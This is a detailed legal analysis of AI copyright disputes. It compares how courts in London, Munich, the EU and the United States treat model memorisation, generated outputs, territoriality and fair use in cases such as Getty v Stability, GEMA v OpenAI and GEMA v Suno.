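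For Stable Diffusion, the researchers had focused on the captions of heavily duplicated images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more controlled test they ran on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the training set, generated about 1.05 million images in total without prompts, and compared these with the originals. They recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.6% of the 50,000 in the set.

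That percentage cannot be applied to Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a far larger dataset. The 74 images in *GenAI Confessions* amount to about one in 79 million entries on the LAION list, but this is not a reliable rate either, because researchers looked where they expected to find memorised pictures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* points out that the earlier methods depend on extra information, such as captions or access to the training set. A photo agency suing over its own pictures would already have much of that information.

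Even good evidence of memorisation would not always lead to liability in Britain. People downloaded version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion from the CompVis pages, and the judge held that Stability was not responsible for those pages. *GenAI Confessions* also lists ten images that version 6 of Midjourney, another image generator, appears to have memorised. But Midjourney is a hosted service that does not offer its weights for download, so British users do not receive a copy.

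The most detailed evidence on particular works comes from language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection used to train several language models. They took passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

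To get the probability of a whole continuation, they multiplied the probabilities of its 50 tokens. The result is tiny unless the model is very sure of nearly every one. Even if it gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would produce the full continuation only about once in 200 attempts:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. On this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for download, had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model produced nearly all of it.

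A UK claim over that model would test the High Court's reading much better than the claim over Stable Diffusion did. Anyone who downloads the model in the UK stores a file from which a computer can recover almost an entire novel. The novel's author could sue over that copy without finding out where Meta had trained the model. An author whose book the model had not memorised would be in the same position as Getty.

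### The Munich rulings

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The case, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), was about nine German song lyrics and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both sides accepted that the training data had included the lyrics. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and it gave recognisable versions of the lyrics.

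OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output, and illustrated this with a riddle of 13 small questions whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering is needed to produce a lyric when the prompt doesn't simply ask for it. GEMA's lawyers had needed only the title and a few follow-up questions. The lyrics were also too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models contained them.

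The court then held that this was copying under German law, which covers any physical fixing of a work that people can perceive, with technical help if necessary. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still counts as a copy, and to a type of JPEG image that scatters its information through the file. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held which lyric.

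OpenAI relied on the German exception for text and data mining, which comes from EU law and, unlike the UK's, can cover commercial work. LG München I held that the exception allows the copies needed to prepare data for analysis, but not copies that remain in the weights. OpenAI had said its models were not designed to reproduce training data. The court replied that unintended copies could hardly have been made for the purpose of data mining. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyright works at all.

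None of this depended on where OpenAI had trained the models, because GEMA's claim was about the copies inside them. OpenAI ran the models on servers in several European locations, including one in Germany. A case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes the court's order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany and lists an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

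GEMA's second case was closer to the London one, because the training had undisputedly taken place abroad. Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from prompts, trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including some it had copied from YouTube by bypassing a barrier against downloading. In LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July, GEMA sued over the music of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". When GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, Suno's service produced recognisable versions of the tunes.

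Suno said that GEMA had provoked these results with thousands of complicated prompts. The court found that only 338 of the 3,779 prompts concerned the six songs, and that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model. The lyrics did not supply the melody either, since a composer can set the same words to completely different tunes. Suno also argued that its model was too small to store its training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs.

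GEMA had submitted only one output for each song, and said it had chosen the most striking. LG München I thought one was enough, because a model can have memorised a song even if the same prompt does not produce the same result every time. The model's calculations always give the same answer to the same input, and any randomness comes in afterwards. The court had also ruled out chance, so one close match seems reasonable proof that the model had memorised a song, but it shows little about how often the model would reproduce it for an ordinary user. A probability like the one Cooper and colleagues calculated would have been more informative.

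The court held that Suno had copied the songs in Germany, even though it had trained the models in America. To make the service faster, Suno had stored the models on servers close to its users, including some in Germany. After the hearing, Suno said it no longer kept any weights there. The court refused to consider this statement because it came too late, and said the statement would not have replaced a binding promise to stop. A hosted provider would make much the same mistake by putting the weights in a London data centre.

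The court also ruled on the American training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the court took jurisdiction under a German statute on collecting societies, which it did not think other copyright owners, such as record labels, could rely on. It then applied American fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses of copyright works, and decided Suno's training did not qualify. Two American decisions had favoured AI developers, but the court distinguished them because the claimants there had not shown that the outputs closely reproduced their works, or that the training had harmed their market. It ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States.

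The decision was not final when Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) appeared in August. The EU's Court of Justice is due to consider memorisation in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. Its ruling could confirm or undermine both Munich decisions, because the German rules on copying implement an EU directive.

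### Whether a prompt reveals a copy or creates one

Some copyright experts dispute that a work is in the weights just because a prompt can produce it. Pinsent Masons reports their view that a model holds information only in atomised form and assembles it in response to a prompt. On this view, no work is fixed in the model, which calculates probabilities, and a copy first exists when the system generates it.

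German academics disagree about the OpenAI ruling. According to a presentation by the law professor Achim Förster (2026), Hofmann finds the reasoning on copies in the model essentially convincing, while Peukert objects that the weights do not represent any particular work and are not a copy in the technical sense. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* disagrees with some of the court's language but accepts that there was a reproduction.

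The critics are right that an output does not always prove that the model holds a copy. A dictionary contains every word of a poem without containing the poem, though a reader given enough instructions could assemble the poem from it. OpenAI's riddle is similar, because the person writing the questions supplies the order of the words. Whether an output is evidence of a copy depends on how much of the work comes from the prompt and how much from the model. When a few opening words produce nearly a whole novel, the prompt has supplied almost none of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cooper and colleagues quote, say the information in such an output must be in the model's parameters because "[t]here is nowhere else it could be."

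The fact that the information is scattered also proves less than the critics suggest, since compressed and encrypted files are just as unreadable without the right software. A better objection is that a decoder returns the same picture every time, whereas a model might return a memorised work once in a thousand attempts. Cooper and colleagues accept that their 0.1% threshold is scientific and that the law may need a higher one. A court would have to decide how likely an output must be before the weights count as a copy. But the argument that a model contains no copy is weak for works it produces reliably from a short prompt.

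### Why London and Munich reached different results

The two courts reached different results mostly because the evidence differed. GEMA claimed that the weights contained its songs and produced outputs that matched them, whereas Getty made no such claim about its photographs. The Munich court also distinguished extracting patterns from a work from taking over its content, and treated only the second as copying in the model. If GEMA had shown no more than Getty did, it would probably have lost its claim over the weights too.

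GEMA also took a different legal route from Getty. It did not need a rule about imports, because it could treat each model stored on a German server as a new copy made in Germany. The nearest British equivalent is primary infringement under sections 16 and 17, which Getty could not use against weights that held no copies. A British claimant might have an easier time with exceptions than GEMA, since the UK's data mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

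English courts do not have to follow the Munich rulings and might not treat memorisation as storage. A developer could rely on the High Court's description of the weights as the product of learnt patterns, and argue that a memorised photograph is a very specific pattern. The claimant could answer that section 17 covers storage "in any medium", a phrase the High Court thought could hardly be broader. The High Court and the Munich judges also both relied on *Austro-Mechana*, an EU decision about cloud storage. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because section 17 applies to reproducing the work and does not require any particular file format.

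Proving memorisation might still be harder in England. The Munich court compared the songs with the outputs and refused Suno's request for an expert report. An English judge would probably hear experts from both sides, as Smith did, and want to know how many attempts it took to produce a matching picture. A photographer could strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with similar photographs that the developer had not used in training. If the model reproduced only the training photograph, it would be much harder to attribute the match to the prompt.

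## Images generated for users in Britain

A generated picture can itself infringe copyright, as well as being evidence of what a model's weights contain. If someone in Leeds types a prompt and the result reproduces a substantial part of a Getty photograph, a copy of that photograph is now on a computer in Leeds, wherever the developer trained the model. A hosted service sends pictures to users in Britain without bringing a copy of the model into the country.

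Training is still relevant to a claim of this kind, because copying means deriving one work from another. Two people who independently make the same picture have not copied each other. The photographer therefore has to show that the developer used the photograph in training, but not where the training took place. Getty did not have to prove use for its 17 main sample works, because Stability had agreed not to dispute it.

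### The claim Getty dropped

In the outputs claim, Getty alleged that Stable Diffusion had generated pictures that reproduced its photographs, and it gave the court examples with the prompts used. Stability then blocked those prompts. The High Court recorded that Getty had abandoned the claim by the time of closing submissions, accepting that the relief it could have won "has now been substantially achieved".

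This decision made sense for Getty, though it did little for other photographers. An injunction was the most useful remedy Getty could have won, and damages for a handful of pictures would probably have been small compared with the cost of proving that each one infringed. But blocking a prompt stops only that wording, and a different prompt might produce the same picture.

Getty's claim might have failed on some of the examples anyway. One of Stability's solicitors had given evidence that the LAION data included other images containing material similar to three of the sample photographs. Stability presumably meant to argue that any resemblance could have come from those images. This is a difficulty with news and sports pictures, because photographers often stand side by side and shoot the same moment. Copyright protects a photographer's choices, such as framing and timing, but does not stop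 anyone else from photographing the same event.

Because Getty withdrew the claim, the court did not decide whether any of the pictures infringed copyright, or who would have been liable if they did. The second question is the more important one for hosted services. Suppose a service abroad sends a near-copy of a photograph to a user in Leeds:

| Step | Where it happens | Possible claim under UK copyright |
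|---|---|---|
| The service generates the picture | On a server abroad | None for this copy |
| The provider sends it to the user | Between the server and Leeds | Communication to the public, if the provider targets the UK |
| The user looks at it | Leeds | Copying, unless the exception for temporary copies applies |
| The user saves it | Leeds | Copying by the user, which the provider may have authorised |
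| The user posts it on a website for British readers | Online, aimed at the UK | Communication to the public by the user |

(If the user has downloaded the model, the first step happens in Leeds as well, and making the picture is copying in the UK.)

The user is the easiest party to locate in Britain. The UK has no general exception for private copying, and a user can infringe without knowing that the photograph exists. But few photographers would want to sue thousands of people over one picture each, so the provider is the obvious defendant.

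A claimant could argue that the provider is liable because it authorised the user's copying. The leading case is *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), about a twin-deck recorder that made it easy to copy music cassettes. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised its customers' copying, because they decided what to record and Amstrad had not claimed to give them permission. An AI company would argue that a prompt box is much the same. That argument is fairly strong when the user uploads a photograph for the model to work from, which Stable Diffusion allows, but much weaker when the user types "football match" and gets somebody's photograph back. That user has not chosen a photograph to copy, unlike a person who copies an album from a cassette. Amstrad also did not supply the music that its customers copied.

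The provider could not avoid a claim for authorising infringement just by being abroad. In *ABKCO v Music Collection International* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that authorisation given outside the UK can infringe if the authorised act takes place in the UK.

### Where an online act takes place

The other argument is that the provider itself communicated the photograph to the public, which under section 20 of the CDPA includes making a work available by electronic transmission. A transmission can begin in one country and end in another, which raises a problem that copying does not. Courts have settled on asking whether the operator targeted the public in the UK, because a test based only on the server's location would let operators avoid UK copyright by renting a server abroad, and a test based only on whether people in Britain could open the page would require every website in the world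 to comply with UK law.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a case about database right. Football Dataco had a database of live information from English and Scottish football matches, such as goals and substitutions. It accused Sportradar, a German company, of taking its data and supplying it from servers in Germany and Austria to the customers of betting websites in Britain. Sportradar argued that anything it did took place where its servers were. The court held that sending data to a user's computer takes place at least in the user's country if there is evidence that the sender intended to target people there, and that it is not enough that people there can access the data. The data concerned British football, and Sportradar had contracts with betting companies that served the British public, both of which could be evidence of targeting.

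*Warner Music v TuneIn* (2021) applied similar thinking to copyright. TuneIn, an American company, ran a website and apps that let people find and play internet radio stations from around the world. Many of the stations had no licence to play music to listeners in Britain. Some were small foreign stations with licences for their own countries, and may never have thought about British listeners. The Court of Appeal still upheld the main findings against TuneIn, because TuneIn had offered those stations as part of a service that it aimed at the British public.

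In *Lifestyle Equities v Amazon* (2024), a trade mark case, the Supreme Court held that Amazon's American website had targeted British shoppers. The site displayed messages to them saying that it could deliver to the UK, and showed which goods could be sent there. The court considered how the site would look to an average consumer, so Amazon did not need to have intended those listings to attract British customers.

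On these cases, it should not be hard to show that a service like DreamStudio targeted the UK, since an English company ran it and offered it to users in Britain among other countries. An American provider might find it easier to argue that it did not target the UK. It would write its website in English anyway, so the language would be weak evidence that it wanted British users. Prices in pounds, advertising in Britain or contracts with British businesses would be better evidence. A provider that took monthly payments from thousands of British subscribers would struggle to deny that it was targeting them, and one that wanted to avoid the UK market could block British users.

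It is less clear that a generated picture reaches a "public", which in copyright law generally means an indefinite and fairly large number of people. Sportradar sent the same scores to everyone, and TuneIn's listeners could all hear the same station, but an image generator may make a picture only once, for one person.

A photographer could reply that a memorised photograph is available to anyone who enters the right prompt, much as a film in an online library is available to anyone who presses play. This argument is convincing if a person's name reliably brings up the same published portrait, but hard to apply to a near-copy that appears once in 10,000 attempts. In that case, the photographer would do better to argue that the user copied the photograph and the provider authorised the copying. No English court has yet had to choose between these arguments for a generative model.

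### Why the watermarks were different

Getty's trade mark claim did reach judgment, and the territorial question was much easier there because the claim concerned what people in Britain see. A UK trade mark gives its owner rights against businesses that use the mark, or something too similar, in the course of trade in the UK. Getty complained that Stable Diffusion put Getty Images and iStock watermarks on the images it generated. To decide that claim, the court did not need to determine where the model was trained or whether model weights could be an "article".

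Stable Diffusion produced watermarks because its training data contained many pictures with the same grey banner across them, and the model learnt the banner as a common feature of photographs. A generated picture with a Getty watermark therefore need not copy any particular Getty photograph, so Getty could win its claim over the watermark without proving that the picture underneath was copied.

Getty supported the claim with pictures that its lawyers had generated in experiments and others that members of the public had posted. It had agreed not to rely on prompts that included its own trade marks, since a user who asks for a Getty watermark would expect to get one. The court told Getty to choose four examples for comparing the watermarks with the registered marks.

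The High Court found infringement in two groups of pictures:

- **iStock watermarks from version 1.** The examples were a picture of spaceships and one known at trial as the "Dreaming Image". On these, the judge found both that the watermark was identical to the registered mark and that it was likely to confuse people. The finding covered version 1 only where people used it through Stability's own hosted services.
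- **Getty Images watermarks from version 2.** The example was a picture of a Japanese temple garden, which came from version 2.1. The watermark was similar to the registered mark but not identical, so Getty had to rely on the likelihood of confusion.

Getty's claim over the XL models and version 1.6 failed because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated either watermark with them. This is also a territorial limit, since Getty had to connect the watermarks to users in Britain, not just show that a model could produce one somewhere in the world. The judge called her findings historic and extremely limited, which seems fair given that they concern old versions and rest on three example pictures.

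Offering a model through DreamStudio could not make Stability an importer, but the company accepted that offering version 1.4 this way could make it liable for trade mark infringement. Getty won on version 1.4 on that basis. Stability was not liable for any watermarks that people in Britain generated after downloading version 1 from the CompVis pages.

Stability's main defence was that the user, a third party, made the image with the model, so any watermark on it was not Stability's own commercial communication. It also argued that watermarks would appear only through "wilful contrivance", meaning that someone would have to deliberately try to produce one.

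For the early versions, the judge rejected both arguments. She found that people in the UK had come across watermarks in real use. She also thought Stability was responsible for them, because the developer controls the training data and can filter out watermarked pictures before training. The user controls only the prompt, and cannot know which prompts will produce a watermark.

That reasoning would help a photographer whose picture appears in response to an ordinary prompt, because the user has no more control over memorised photographs than over watermarks. But it would not decide a copyright claim, because the trade mark question was whether Stability had used a sign in its own business. For copyright, the court would have to ask whether Stability had copied the photograph in the UK, communicated it to the public or authorised someone else to copy it. *Amstrad* shows that a company can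 sell a machine that makes infringement very easy without authorising the infringement.

### The opinion on Google's Gemini

The EU's Court of Justice is considering some of these questions in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent lawyer at the court who proposes an answer before the judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, a week before Getty's appeal.

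The dispute began with dolphins. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains, someone later asked Google's chatbot for a summary of the article. The chatbot described a special pool that measured 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and said that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, so the invention was not even consistent.)

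Like Company is relying on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described the opinion more loosely, as a warning about copyright rules.

Gemini can search the web while answering a question and use what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, sets out when he thinks this can infringe the publisher's right to control reproduction. He would look at whether the chatbot got to the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's wording and form so recognisably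 that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts themselves.

Like Company's example looks weak on that approach, because its article was free to read and most of what the chatbot said about the dolphins was made up. But Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. According to Rijo, he also did not think that paraphrasing an article always avoids infringement.

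In Szpunar's opinion, a chatbot generally makes an article available to the public when its answers to questions about the article *systematically* reproduce the form of expression in a recognisable way. Applied to pictures, that test would favour a photographer whose portrait appears whenever someone enters the sitter's name, but would not cover a single near-copy. Szpunar would also hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. Stability's blocking of prompts would be relevant to the second condition, but blocking only the examples in a claimant's court papers might not be enough.

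The comparison is limited because Gemini had fetched the article from the web. With Stable Diffusion, any copying has to come from the weights or from something the user uploaded.

Szpunar (2026) states in a heading of his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers "in accordance with the principle of territoriality". He discussed training outside the EU separately, among points he considered hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he advised the judges not to answer any of the questions about training. He added, provisionally, that the EU's data mining exception generally permits it. If the judges take his advice, their ruling may do much less than people had expected to settle the German argument about whether model weights contain copies.

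None of this binds an English court. An advocate general's opinion does not bind even the Court of Justice, whose judges have only just begun deliberating, and their judgment won't bind UK courts either. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, a UK court may consider decisions that the EU court makes after 31 December 2020 but need not follow them. The UK also never created the press publishers' right, because it left the EU before the deadline for doing so and decided not to adopt the directive. A British newspaper with the same complaint would have to rely on ordinary copyright in its articles.

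*Football Dataco*, by contrast, dates from 2012, and decisions from before the cut-off generally still bind the lower courts, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. The Court of Appeal had recently gained that power when it decided *TuneIn*, but it declined to depart from the EU case law on communication to the public.

English judges may still find Szpunar's opinion useful. Smith relied on *Austro-Mechana*, the EU decision on cloud storage, although she didn't have to follow it. But Szpunar's opinion isn't binding, so it has to persuade by its reasoning, some of which is open to attack. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers are able to bargain with companies like Google, which he says no competition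 authority has found. That criticism matters more to the balance Szpunar struck between publishers and AI companies than to his view that a recognisable copy in an answer can infringe, and an English court could accept that view without accepting the balance.

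## Suing in the country where the model was trained

Getty asked for additional damages, an extra sum that English courts can award for flagrant infringement, and accused Stability of infringing several kinds of right "on a blatant and widespread scale". In paragraph 756 of the 2025 judgment, Smith refused to award them because she had found only a few trade mark infringements. But she added that Getty "may be able to maintain such a case" in the place where the model "was in fact trained".

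She was talking about extra damages, so the remark isn't a ruling that Getty could win a copyright claim abroad. But it does show that training a model outside Britain gives a developer only limited protection from copyright claims. American copyright law covers a copy made in Virginia even though the CDPA does not, and Getty had already been suing Stability in the United States for more than two and a half years.

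### Getty's American lawsuit

Getty sued in the federal court in Delaware on 3 February 2023, eighteen days after it issued its claim in London. An American court can decide a case against a company only if it has personal jurisdiction, which requires the company to have enough connection with the place. One of the Stability companies is incorporated in Delaware, but Getty says it is a shell with no employees. The English company, Stability AI Ltd, ran the business from London.

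Stability asked the Delaware court to send the case to the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, and admitted that the court there had jurisdiction. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) quotes the facts Stability gave in support. In 2023 about 56 people in the United States worked for the English company, more than a fifth of them in California, and it had spent over $3.75 million with Californian suppliers. Stability also conceded that some of its people in California had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Getty's case in the United States relies partly on the same American computers that Stability had used in London to answer the training claim.

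The Delaware court had not ruled on the request when Getty dropped the case on 14 August 2025 and filed a new one in California the same day. Getty alleges that Stability trained its models, downloaded Getty's pictures and stored training data in the United States. It also alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs, but Getty is suing over only 25,647 of them, all of which are on the US copyright register. The owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing.

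Registration also makes statutory damages possible, which a court can award without proof of what the owner lost. They normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If Getty proved infringement of all 25,647 photographs, had registered them early enough and persuaded the court to count each one separately, the range would be very wide:

25,647 × $750 ≈ $19 million

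25,647 × $150,000 ≈ $3.85 billion

A jury would be unlikely to award anything close to the top figure. But English law has no equivalent, so training in America can expose a developer to much larger damages than training in Britain.

Stability moved to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims, all but the copyright claim. The Daily Journal's *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim over watermark intent standard* (2026) reports that the judge, Trina Thompson, questioned at the April 2026 hearing whether the case belonged in California at all. On that point, her written ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), mentions only that Stability had admitted jurisdiction. She let five of the six claims continue, including one that the distorted watermarks damage a famous brand. Getty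 had lost a similar claim in London.

The judge dismissed the claim that the watermarks were false copyright information, but allowed Getty to amend it. Getty had to allege that Stability knew the information was false and intended it to help or hide infringement. She thought Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but not intention, because in its complaint Getty seemed to describe the watermarks as a by-product of training. At this stage she had to assume that Getty's allegations were true, so the ruling is little indication of who will win.

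The copyright claim is also wider than the one Getty has left in London. In Getty Images and Stability AI's *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Getty lists both the copying for training and the pictures that the model generates, so it is still pursuing in California the outputs claim it abandoned in London. Getty wants the court to order the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its content without permission. If the order covered Stability's copies everywhere, it could also end the company's distribution of those models in Britain, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

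A decision in Getty's American case is some way off. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the timetable required the two sides to try mediation by 19 October 2026. The judge is due to hear arguments for deciding the case without a trial on 13 July 2027, and a jury trial would start on 18 January 2028. A group of artists is suing Stability and three other companies in the same court, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) puts the equivalent hearing in that case on 29 September 2027. If these dates hold, Getty's case may produce the first American ruling on whether Stability needed permission to train an image generator.

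### Using the London findings in California

On the day of the London judgment, Getty Images (2025) announced that it would take "findings of fact from the UK ruling" into its American case. Two days later, Getty and Stability AI told the Californian court that they had not yet narrowed any issues.

The English findings may help Getty less than it hoped. Smith did not find how many of Getty's works Stability had used. Stability admitted, only for the purposes of the English case, that the LAION list included 12.3 million Getty items, so Getty may have to prove that number in the United States. American courts can treat a point as settled between the same parties if an earlier court had to decide it to reach its result. Smith's findings on what Stability knew would be hard to use in this way, because she dismissed the copyright claim for a different reason.

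The evidence behind the findings may be more useful to Getty than the findings themselves. Staff messages about watermarks in the dataset are now public, and Getty can ask for the originals in the California case. Stability can also use the judgment, because Getty alleges there that Stability's personnel followed the LAION links and copied the pictures, while Smith found that, for the first version of the model, Stability had only assisted the German researchers.

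Getty has also warned the Californian court that it may need evidence from people in Britain and Germany who worked on the models. The computers' location in America is less of a problem in California than it was in London, where Getty had to show that copying took place in Britain. But many of the people who used those computers live in Europe.

### Which law and which court

Which country's copyright Stability infringed, if any, is a separate question from which country's courts can hear the claim.

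Getty has a separate copyright in its photographs in each country, so copying one in Virginia can infringe only the American copyright. A judge in London may still be able to hear a claim for that infringement if the judge applies American law.

Under Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, courts apply the law of "the country for which protection is claimed". If Getty asked an English court to protect its American copyright, the court would therefore apply American copyright law. McParland explains in *Post Brexit choice of law in intellectual property torts in the UK* that Britain kept this rule after Brexit, along with a ban on agreeing to use a different country's law.

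It was doubtful whether an English court would hear such a claim until 2011, when the Supreme Court decided a dispute about *Star Wars* helmets. Andrew Ainsworth had made 50 Imperial Stormtrooper helmets in England for the first film. In 2004 he used his original tools to make more for the public, and sold between $8,000 and $30,000 of goods to buyers in the United States. Lucasfilm sued him in California and won $20 million by default, half of it under a rule that tripled damages. The English courts refused to enforce that judgment because the Californian court had no personal jurisdiction over him. Lucasfilm also lost under UK copyright law because the helmets did not count as sculptures. That left its American copyright, which it asked the English courts to enforce.

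The Court of Appeal refused because English courts had long declined to decide who owned foreign land or whether someone had trespassed on it, and it thought the same principle covered foreign copyright. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Lucasfilm Limited and others (Appellants) v Ainsworth and another (Respondents)* (2011). Parliament had abolished most of the trespass rule in 1982. In 1995 it had abolished another rule, under which a claim over a wrong committed abroad could succeed only if the act was also a wrong under English law. That rule would have defeated a claim like Getty's, because copying in Virginia does not infringe UK copyright.

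Lord Walker and Lord Collins accepted that patents might be different, at least in disputes about validity. A government grants a patent, and a foreign judge who cancels one interferes with that government's decision. Copyright normally arises without any grant. They concluded that an English court can hear a claim for infringement of foreign copyright "of the present kind" if it has personal jurisdiction over the defendant. They also saw no objection to an English injunction against acts in another country.

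### An American copyright claim in London

Getty could therefore have asked the High Court to decide whether Stability had infringed its American copyrights. Jurisdiction over Stability AI Ltd would have been simple to establish because the company is English, and Stability's billing records would have helped Getty show that the copying took place in America.

Stability could have asked the English court to decline the case on the ground that America was a more suitable place to hear it. At the time of the *Star Wars* decision, EU law prevented English courts from declining cases on that ground when the defendant was based in England, but that restriction ended when Britain left the EU's system. Getty's lawsuit in Delaware would have given Stability a reason to ask, but Stability was disputing the Delaware court's jurisdiction, so California would have been a more natural suggestion.

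The hardest part would have been the American defence of fair use, because American judges were still working out how it applies to AI. In English courts, the parties have to prove foreign law, usually with expert witnesses. Smith had already heard evidence about New York law for the dispute over Getty's licences, but fair use would have been far more difficult to prove. American law would also have determined who was responsible for another person's copying, which might have changed the position on the first version of Stable Diffusion.

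Getty could also have argued that it could sue in London over photographs it had not registered in the United States, which might have changed the number of photographs in the case. In Lucasfilm's case, the UK Supreme Court treated American registration as a condition for suing in American courts, not for holding copyright. But a judge would have decided the whole case without a jury, and it is unclear whether the judge would have awarded American statutory damages.

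The Munich court has already ruled on Suno's training in the United States, although it relied on a German statute for its jurisdiction. Under *Lucasfilm*, developers based in Britain who rent computers abroad change which copyright law applies to the training, but they may still be sued over it in the English courts.

### How the answer changes with the country

American law has no exception specifically for training. A court weighs four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. Getty Images and Stability AI told the Californian court that fair use would be Stability's main defence.

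Two judges in that court ruled on training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, and so was its scanning of print books it had bought. But he held that it was not fair use to download millions of pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion.

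In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Alsup had rejected that kind of argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Meta's case isn't over either. *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the court will hear arguments in February 2027 about Meta's alleged distribution of books through file-sharing.

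Getty's facts fit Chhabria's argument better than the authors' facts did. Getty's customers buy pictures to illustrate articles and advertisements, and a generated picture can often serve the same purpose. Getty also says it has licensed millions of items for AI development, but both judges refused to count lost training-licence fees as market harm, so competition from generated pictures is probably its stronger argument.

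The Third Circuit, the first appeal court to rule on AI training, reached the opposite result from the two Californian judges. On 29 September 2026, it held that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. As The Rio Times explained in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

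The ruling also shows that where a claimant sues can matter within one country. Federal judges in Delaware must follow the ROSS decision because Delaware is in the Third Circuit, but those in California can disagree with it. Getty left Delaware thirteen months before the decision and so lost the benefit of a binding precedent, although Stability would have argued that the precedent did not cover image generators.

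Japan and Singapore have written exceptions that are much easier for a commercial developer to use. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work for data analysis, or for another purpose that does not involve people enjoying what the work expresses. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database sold for data analysis. Getty licenses its collection for machine learning, so it could argue in Japan that training on its pictures causes this kind of harm, but a developer that had collected individual pictures from the open web would have a good counterargument.

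Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using pictures to train a program to recognise images. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it cannot bypass a paywall, and it can share the copies only for limited purposes such as checking the results. A contract cannot remove the exception, so the ban on data mining in Getty's website terms would probably have no effect in Singapore on a developer who met the other conditions.

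| Where the copying happens | Main rule a developer would rely on | Does it cover commercial training? | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Section 29A | No | Any commercial purpose |
| United States | Fair use | Sometimes | Pirated sources, or harm to the market for the works |
| Japan | Article 30-4 | Yes | A purpose of reproducing the works' expression, or unreasonable harm to the owner |
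| Singapore | Section 244 | Yes | No lawful access, or sharing the copies too widely |

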